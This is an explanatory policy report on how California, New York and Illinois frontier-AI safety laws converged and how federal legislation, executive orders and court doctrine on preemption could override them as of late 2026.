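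No comparable study of American AI laws exists, partly because several of the main laws take effect only in January 2027. Researchers would need to know which features companies withhold in each state, and no public register records this. They would also need to count products that companies never launched, which help pages don't mention. Ash's departure from Illinois became news because the app notified its users, but a start-up that leaves a state out of its launch without announcing it may never appear in the evidence.

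## Can states bring their AI laws into line without Congress?

States have mostly aligned their laws on frontier developers without Congress. California, New York and Illinois passed very similar statutes within ten months, although no federal law or uniform act required them to. They have made much less progress in sharing enforcement, so a developer still has to report the same incident to three states. In child custody, by contrast, states agreed on which state's court should decide a case but kept their own rules about who should raise the child.

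### The routes open to states

The simplest way for states to align their AI laws is for a legislator to copy another state's statute, change the names of the agencies and introduce it as a bill. The states don't have to negotiate, but nothing stops them from later amending their laws in different ways.

Legislators can also draft bills together before any state has acted. The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, which Connecticut state senator James Maroney helped to start, brought together lawmakers from more than 45 states. Similar bills on high-risk AI appeared in Connecticut, Colorado and Virginia. Connecticut's bill failed in 2024, Virginia's was vetoed by the governor in 2025, and Colorado's passed but has since been replaced. The group could give legislators a common vocabulary, but it could not ensure that their bills became law.

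A uniform act is more formal. The Uniform Law Commission, whose marriage evasion act failed, drafts the text, and each state legislature decides whether to enact it.

An interstate compact binds states more tightly, because it is a contract between them that overrides a member's conflicting statutes. The Constitution requires Congress to consent to compacts, but in *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), the Supreme Court limited this requirement to compacts that increase the states' power at the federal government's expense. One possible model is an insurance compact that most states have joined. It lets an insurer file a life insurance policy with one joint commission and, once the commission approves it, sell the policy in all the member states. No comparable compact for AI developers appears to exist.

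A state can also act alone by accepting compliance with another government's rules in place of its own. All three frontier laws allow this for certain federal rules, but none allows it for another state's rules.

Finally, attorneys general can create a common rule by suing together. In 1998, 46 states settled with the largest tobacco companies on terms that restricted cigarette advertising. A similar settlement could bind an AI company across the country, though not its competitors. So far, attorneys general have done more to organise than to set common terms. Orrick's *AI Law Center January 2026 Updates* (2026) reports that the Attorney General Alliance's AI task force held its first meeting and that, separately, 24 attorneys general from both parties opposed efforts by the Federal Communications Commission that could override state AI laws.

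### What New York and Illinois copied

New York copied even the introductory findings of California's law. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) lists "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI for New Yorkers, although wildfires are a more obvious concern in California. The same words appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California statute.

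| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
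| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Filing that names the owners | No | Every two years | Every year |

The three states also define catastrophic risk in almost identical words and list the same four kinds of critical safety incident. An event that a developer must report in one state should therefore count in the others.

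Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* borrows from both earlier laws. It uses California's wording for the safety framework instead of New York's more demanding version, but follows New York on the 72-hour deadline and the ownership filing. The penalties also match New York's, at least in the version that the General Assembly's first chamber passed.

The audit is Illinois's main addition. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must be able to see unredacted safety documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with Illinois's rules on frameworks and transparency, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within thirty days.

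The audit requirement also makes the Illinois act harder to satisfy through federal rules. Illinois will accept a federal incident-reporting standard only if the federal regime also requires equivalent independent audits. But a developer that follows such a regime can satisfy the whole Illinois act, whereas in the other two states it satisfies only the reporting duty.

The laws could diverge again. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. New York's new office will make recommendations from 2028, and Illinois's emergency agency from 2029. If California raised its computing threshold, the other two states would keep the old one until their legislatures changed it.

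The copying has not spread far, either. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, counted 276 AI-related state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them, in 12 states, specifically regulated developers or deployers, so most states had not yet taken a position. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists frontier bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also rely on published safety frameworks.

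Three states may be enough in this field, though. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says they have created "essentially a national framework". This is plausible because few companies train such large models, and most of those companies have customers in all three states.

### Did lobbyists or governors drive the convergence?

Lobbying and a governor's veto helped decide which version of California's AI law spread. The first version, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits and the ability to shut a model down. It attracted what MultiState (2025) calls "a massive amount of media and lobbying attention", and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he described it as a blueprint for other states.

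New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Her power to veto the bill gave her leverage to obtain amendments before signing it. MultiState reports that California's language replaced much of the text, although some of New York's provisions survived. Andrews writes in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes came after pressure from the technology industry conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

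Lobbying helps explain why New York settled on a law close to California's lighter one. It explains Illinois less well, because Illinois required the audits that California had rejected and that, according to MultiState, New York dropped from earlier drafts. State officials also had their own reason to align their laws. MultiState suggested in 2025 that similar laws in two large states might better withstand federal preemption.

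*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) says the three laws appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set". *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) similarly describes the Illinois law as building on the other two to create a state-led national standard. The shared wording cannot prove coordination, because a legislature can copy a published statute without consulting the state that wrote it.

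Illinois's law is further evidence against the prediction that states will agree on procedure before they agree on contested substance. It doesn't count against the prediction, though, if the substance was no longer very contested after the strongest duties were dropped. Even *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point".

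### One court for each child

Before 1968, a parent who had lost a custody case, or expected to lose one, could take the child to another state and try again. In the 1940s, a mother left New York for Florida with her son and sued for divorce. The day before the Florida court gave her custody, the boy's father took him back to New York. A New York court then gave the father visiting rights that the Florida order lacked. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed this in *Halvey v. Halvey* (1947) because a Florida court could also have changed the order, and New York did not have to treat it as more binding than Florida did.

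The Uniform Child Custody Jurisdiction Act of 1968 was meant to stop these second attempts. It gave power over a case to the child's home state, where the child had lived with a parent for at least six months. But it also let a court hear a case if the child and a parent had a significant connection with its state, so two states could both qualify. A parent could also look for a state that had not adopted the act.

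Congress closed much of this gap with the Parental Kidnapping Prevention Act of 1980. It required every state to honour custody orders that met federal standards, and it gave the home state priority. A new uniform act in 1997 wrote that priority into state law. It also gave the court that made the first order exclusive power to change it, normally while the child or a parent remained in the state.

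Suppose a father takes his daughter from the family's home in Ohio to Florida in June and asks a Florida court for custody in September. Ohio is still her home state, because her mother lives there and the girl left less than six months ago. The Florida judge can issue a temporary order to protect her from danger but must otherwise leave the case to the Ohio court, unless that court declines it. The Ohio judge then applies Ohio's standard for what is best for her, and Florida courts must enforce the result. But if the mother waits, Florida can become the home state after six months.

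Every state eventually adopted the 1968 act, and nearly all have adopted the 1997 one. Legislatures had to change little, because the acts left each state's custody standards alone. Every state also had residents whose children someone might take elsewhere, and none earned money from custody disputes as Nevada did from divorce. The federal act gave states less reason to refuse to join, since they already had to honour other states' orders whether or not they joined.

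Getting every state to adopt the same child support law took federal pressure. About 35 states had voluntarily adopted the Uniform Interstate Family Support Act by 1996, when Congress made adoption a condition of federal funding. The others followed by 1998. In 2015, an Idaho legislative committee rejected an update to the act by one vote, partly because some members feared it would make the state enforce Islamic law. Federal officials warned that Idaho could lose its funding, and the legislature passed the update in a special session the next month.

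### Is the Uniform Law Commission working on AI?

The Uniform Law Commission has done some work on AI, but it has no active project to regulate private AI developers. A study committee first recommends whether to draft an act. Drafting then typically takes at least two years, according to the Commission's *Drafting Committees*. At least twenty states must approve the text at an annual meeting before the Commission offers it to legislatures, as its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) explains.

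In September 2023, the Uniform Law Commission announced a committee to study how state governments themselves use AI. The committee's instructions, as reproduced by the Consumer Data Industry Association, cover purchasing, audits, bias and appeals. The Commission's *Study Committees* still listed the committee in spring 2026, along with others on brain data and children's online safety. A drafting project on sexual deepfakes was inactive.

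None of the seven committees that the Uniform Law Commission announced in February 2026 concerned AI. Their subjects included deed fraud and pet custody after divorce. The four acts that the Commission approved in July did not concern AI either (Stradley Ronon, *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting*, 2026).

The American Law Institute has a project closer to the subject, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, whose advisers met in June 2026. But the project concerns who pays for harm, and its principles will not bind a state unless its judges or legislators choose to follow them.

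### A home state for AI developers?

The closest equivalent to the custody acts would assign each frontier developer to a lead state. The developer would send its incident reports, ownership filing and audits there, and other states would accept that state's supervision. If the developer's main office determined the lead state, California would supervise many of the largest companies.

However, a lead-state rule would give developers a reason to move that they mostly lack now, because moving their main office could get them a more lenient supervisor. Europe has had a similar problem with its privacy law, under which a company's main supervisor is the country where it has its main European establishment. For many American technology companies, that is Ireland. In 2023, a board of European regulators had to order Ireland to fine Meta, and the fine came to €1.2 billion.

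States could reduce this risk by accepting a lead state only if its law met a minimum standard. Even then, New York and Illinois would lose some control over companies whose products their residents use. Illinois would also lose its audit requirement unless the minimum standard included one, since California does not require an audit.

A less ambitious option would be for states to accept each other's reports and audits. New York's clause on federal incident-reporting rules requires the developer to send the state a copy of each report. The legislature could extend that arrangement to equivalent state rules by changing a few words. Mutual acceptance of audits would matter only once a second state required them. Developers would then avoid paying for the same inspection twice, but auditors would lose business, and regulators who wanted to set different questions would be less able to do so.

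The main proposals so far rely on governments other than the states. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they followed the European Union's code of practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 3444, an Illinois bill introduced in February 2026, contained a similar provision. According to the summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), the bill would also have protected developers that met its publication requirements from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. People injured by a developer's ordinary carelessness would have lost the most. The legislature passed SB 315, which contains neither provision.

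No state appears to have adopted a lead-state rule or agreed to accept another state's AI audits. Companies have only a modest reason to press for shared reporting, because sending one incident report to three offices takes little work. Those that want Congress to override state laws may even prefer the duplication, since it supports their complaint that the laws are a patchwork.

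## How might federal law override state AI laws?

Congress can override state AI laws by passing a statute, but it had not done so by early December 2026. President Trump has tried to restrain the states without Congress, through lawsuits, threats to withhold grants and statements from federal agencies, none of which cancels a state law. Colorado's act on automated decisions will take effect in January 2027 unless a court blocks it, the state changes it again or valid federal law displaces it.

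### The forms preemption can take

Under express preemption, a federal statute describes the state laws it displaces. The Great American AI Act, a draft House bill of June 2026, would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Courts start with the wording of such a clause. The Supreme Court said in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) that judges should not begin by presuming that the clause spares state law.

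Conflict preemption applies even when a federal law has no preemption clause. It overrides a state law when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. If a federal export order forbade a developer to reveal how its model finds flaws in banking software, while a state required the developer to publish its test results, the federal order would prevail. California's SB 53 avoids this clash by allowing redactions. Obstruction is harder to predict. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver sued Honda for not fitting an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices, and the Supreme Court held that a state injury suit could not take that choice away.

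Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law. The usual example is nuclear power, where the Supreme Court reserved radiation safety to the federal government in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983) but let California halt new plants for economic reasons. No federal AI statute is nearly that thorough. If Congress required a licence for every frontier model, a developer could argue that Congress had taken over the field of frontier safety, unless the statute expressly preserved state laws.

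Congress also decides how much room to leave states. A ceiling sets the most that states may require. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would have stopped Illinois from requiring stricter safety audits than the federal ones. A floor sets only a minimum, so Illinois could keep a stricter audit under the bill's November revision. A moratorium, like the one Congress considered in 2025, bars states from regulating for a period and need not put any federal rule in place.

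### What Washington has tried so far

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models and automated decision systems, while sparing laws that made AI easier to use. Utah could probably have kept its waivers for AI companies, while Colorado would probably have been unable to enforce its rules on automated decisions. Negotiators cut the term to five years, but the compromise collapsed, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because supporters had given up by then. Still, the main House proposals since then have offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws.

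In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws, and tied some federal broadband money to states' restraint in regulating AI. An executive order binds federal agencies but not states, so the force of each provision depends on the powers the agency already has.

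The task force needs a legal ground for every suit, such as the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado, but Colorado replaced its act before any ruling. The Commerce Department's list identifies targets for the task force and states that might lose money, but being listed does not suspend a law.

The order threatened the broadband money that states had left after paying for approved networks under a programme of about $42 billion, which Congress created in 2021. Congress may attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly, they relate to the programme's purpose and they do not coerce the states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. An agency, however, can impose only the conditions that a statute authorises,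 and the 2021 statute does not mention AI laws. A state that lost money would therefore have a stronger case than Kansas had when it challenged the child support condition.

In March 2026 the White House published a nonbinding framework that asked Congress to override state rules on AI development. White House officials also pressed legislators over AI bills in Tennessee, Missouri, Utah and Florida, all states with Republican majorities. This may achieve more than the order, because legislators can drop a bill without a court ruling. But bills fail for many reasons, so the effect of this pressure is hard to measure. Colorado, Minnesota and Illinois all enacted AI laws after the framework appeared.

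The executive order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when a state law that makes an AI system alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deception. The FTC proposed a policy statement on July 1, 2026. The theory is a kind of conflict preemption. If a state required a hiring tool to misreport its scores, for example, the vendor could comply only by deceiving its customers. Colorado's new act does not require such misreporting.

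Even a final FTC statement would not bind a court. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a patient who lost an arm after an injection sued the drug's maker over its warning label. The Food and Drug Administration had announced that its approval of a label barred such suits, but the Supreme Court did not defer to that view. A company could cite the FTC's view in a lawsuit, but the proposed statement has not changed any state's law.

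The administration has also begun to supervise developers directly. In June it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Neither step displaces state law, so a developer can meet the White House's requirements this year and also comply with Illinois's when its audits begin in 2028.

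### The bills before Congress

The Great American AI Act came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte accepted real duties for developers, and Trahan accepted broad preemption. Because of this compromise, Bullock says, "everyone hates it". In July the two introduced the act's frontier-safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees. Trahan revised the bill in November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, and two stronger proposals followed in early December.

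| Bill | Main federal rules | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Safety plans, incident reports, licensed auditors | Displaces laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July) | Similar, plus emergency orders to halt a model | Ceiling on three subjects, with no expiry date |
| FRONTIER Act (revised, November) | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws survive |
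| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat) | Federal approval before an advanced model's release | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards, liability for models' unintended acts | Stronger state laws survive |

MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on private bodies called independent verification organisations to assess developers, whereas SAFE would have the government test models. SAFE would also let a federal agency make developers "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. But most of SAFE's measures would begin only after eighteen months, and states could legislate in the meantime.

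### Applying the words to state laws

The June draft would displace state laws "specifically regulating" AI development but not those on "post-deployment activities". *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says the draft would turn the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws into national standards. The draft would also displace California's AB 2013, which requires developers of any size to summarise their training data. It would not require the same of start-ups or open-source developers, so for them this part of the draft would work like a three-year moratorium.

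How much else would be overridden depends on whether a court looks at a law's wording or its effect. Bullock expects courts to look at the effect, and cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court treated the sales ban as a rule on how slaughterhouses operate and struck it down. California later won its other pork case because no federal statute overrode the law in that case.

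On this reading, Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace Colorado's act on automated decisions, but that seems too sweeping. A landlord who must explain a rejection and offer human review is using a finished product, so those duties fall under the exception for deployment. The developer's duty to document its training data and the software's limits is more likely to be displaced, though a developer could meet it without changing its training. Texas's ban on developing AI with the aim of producing child sexual abuse material looks more vulnerable because it explicitly covers development.

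Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, July 2026) would bar any state law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reporting. It would not override Colorado's act, whose documentation duty is unrelated to catastrophic risk. States could also still protect minors from AI and regulate businesses that use AI but do not develop it.

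Illinois's SB 315 would lose most of its content, because its yearly audit, published safety framework and 72-hour incident reports all fall within the three areas. Its ownership filing and whistleblower rules probably fall outside them, so Illinois might keep those. Keeping the whistleblower rules would matter because the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, an omission that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized.

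The word "new" is also ambiguous. If it means new after the federal act, the clause would not apply to SB 315, because Illinois passed that law first. That would defeat the sponsors' purpose, since the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 315 among the clause's targets. If "new" means additional to federal duties, Illinois could still enforce a copy of the federal rule. A court would probably prefer the second reading, but Congress could remove the ambiguity by deleting the word.

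The federal audit would also cover different companies. Illinois requires an audit of frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The July bill would cover frontier developers that, in the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A frontier developer with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI development spending in that period would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one.

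States would keep a role in enforcement. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive confidential reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But under the bill's rules on independent verification, a federal suit would pause a state's suit over the same violations. An administration that wanted to go easy on a developer could therefore file first and settle for a small penalty.

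### Should there be one national rule?

The sponsors argue that developers need one clear standard. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, quotes Representative Scott Peters contrasting such a standard with "a fifty-state patchwork". American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports the related argument that consistent standards support innovation. For frontier safety, these arguments are weaker than they sound because the three state laws largely agree.

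A better argument for federal law is that the federal government has more capacity to oversee developers. Bullock points out that Illinois's act tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards but gives no agency express power to write them. Developers choose and pay their auditors, who may start to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licences of lax ones. California has a similar problem with safety frameworks. According to Bullock, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones, general document, and the state has no realistic way to demand more.

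This argument supports a federal law but does not require Congress to remove the states' laws. Bullock, who makes it, concludes that the June draft would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its preemption. The usual objection to two layers of regulation is that companies would pay for compliance twice. The state laws already address part of this problem by accepting some equivalent federal rules, so a good federal floor would remove some of the duplication without a preemption clause.

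Supporters of state authority mainly point to Congress's record. Public Citizen objected in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* that the June draft would leave oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. Bullock adds that the most important laws may be ones nobody has written yet. States passed the current frontier laws as a foundation, and more capable models could make stronger laws politically possible in 2027 or 2028. A federal ceiling would block those laws, and Congress might take years to replace it.

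The June draft's three-year expiry date and the federal agency's power to update its rules partly address this worry. The July bill dropped the expiry date. It also gave the agency 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks but did not delay preemption to match, so state rules could lapse before the federal ones were ready. In reactions collected by Capitol Releases, some commenters welcomed the narrower preemption, and one asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements were ready, which would place little extra burden on developers.

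A stronger objection to state authority is that a single state could impose a training rule that developers would have to follow nationwide. None of the three frontier laws does this. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. This is some evidence that an extreme state law is unlikely, but it covers only a few years and a few legislatures. If two states passed incompatible training rules, the case for a federal ceiling on such rules would become much stronger. The case for a ceiling on disclosure and audit requirements is weak because those requirements seldom conflict.

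### A Democratic House from January 2027

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats take control of the House that month. They will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote, which makes a broad ceiling much less likely. The House Democrats' AI commission had already said that the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Republicans will also lose the option they used in 2025 of putting the moratorium into a budget bill that needs only a simple majority in each chamber.

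Congress might not pass a floor instead. Most bills need sixty votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto any bill that passes. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies, though its demand for outside auditors suggests its position has shifted since June. Preemption also divides Republicans. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Representative Chip Roy of Texas rejected preemption outright.

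State laws seem most likely to stay in force in 2027 while Congress argues about what to add to them. None of the three current bills would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". A serious AI accident could speed up a federal law, but it would probably also make legislators less willing to weaken state ones. Meanwhile, the task force can keep suing states. The House can question the task force's officials, but it cannot cut off their funding unless the Senate agrees and either the president signs the bill or Congress overrides a veto.

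### What arbitrage would survive?

A federal floor, or minimum standard that states could exceed, would give companies less reason to avoid strict states. If federal law required a yearly audit everywhere, a developer that withdrew from Illinois would save only the cost of meeting Illinois's additional requirements. It would still lose its Illinois customers, so few developers would leave. The floor would also stop lenient states from attracting developers by offering no safety rules.

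A federal ceiling like the one in July's bill would remove the differences between state frontier AI laws, but those laws have produced little arbitrage so far. Companies have withdrawn products because of laws on face scans, therapy chatbots and age checks, most of which the bill would not override. Google could still keep Ask Photos out of Illinois under either approach. The bill also preserves generally applicable state law, so injured users and developers would still dispute which state's law applies and which court decides.

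The June draft would have created a new kind of arbitrage over whether a state law was labeled as regulating training or deployment. A company facing a chatbot law could argue that the state was regulating how it trained the model, while legislators would learn to write every rule as one about deployment. Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state laws do not clearly separate the two. Federal appeals courts might also disagree, so the same chatbot rule could be enforceable in Colorado but preempted in Florida until the Supreme Court settled the question.

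Under the July bill, the largest developers would also choose their own auditor from federally licensed verification organisations, and they would have reason to choose a lenient one. The auditor would be immune from suits over catastrophic harm unless it had committed wilful misconduct. In that case, the court would generally apply the law of the state where the misconduct occurred, including that state's choice-of-law rules. An auditor might therefore choose to work in a state with favourable law, though it would gain little because such cases already require a high standard of proof.

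The computing threshold would be the largest loophole. A developer that kept every model below 10²⁶ training operations would be exempt from the July bill's safety rules, and the agency could raise that threshold but not lower it. The bill's preemption clause, however, protects anyone who builds an AI model of any size. If developers found ways to build dangerous models with less computation, the federal rules would not cover them, and no state could require safety disclosures or audits aimed at them. If the federal rules were only a minimum standard, Illinois could lower its own threshold to cover those developers.
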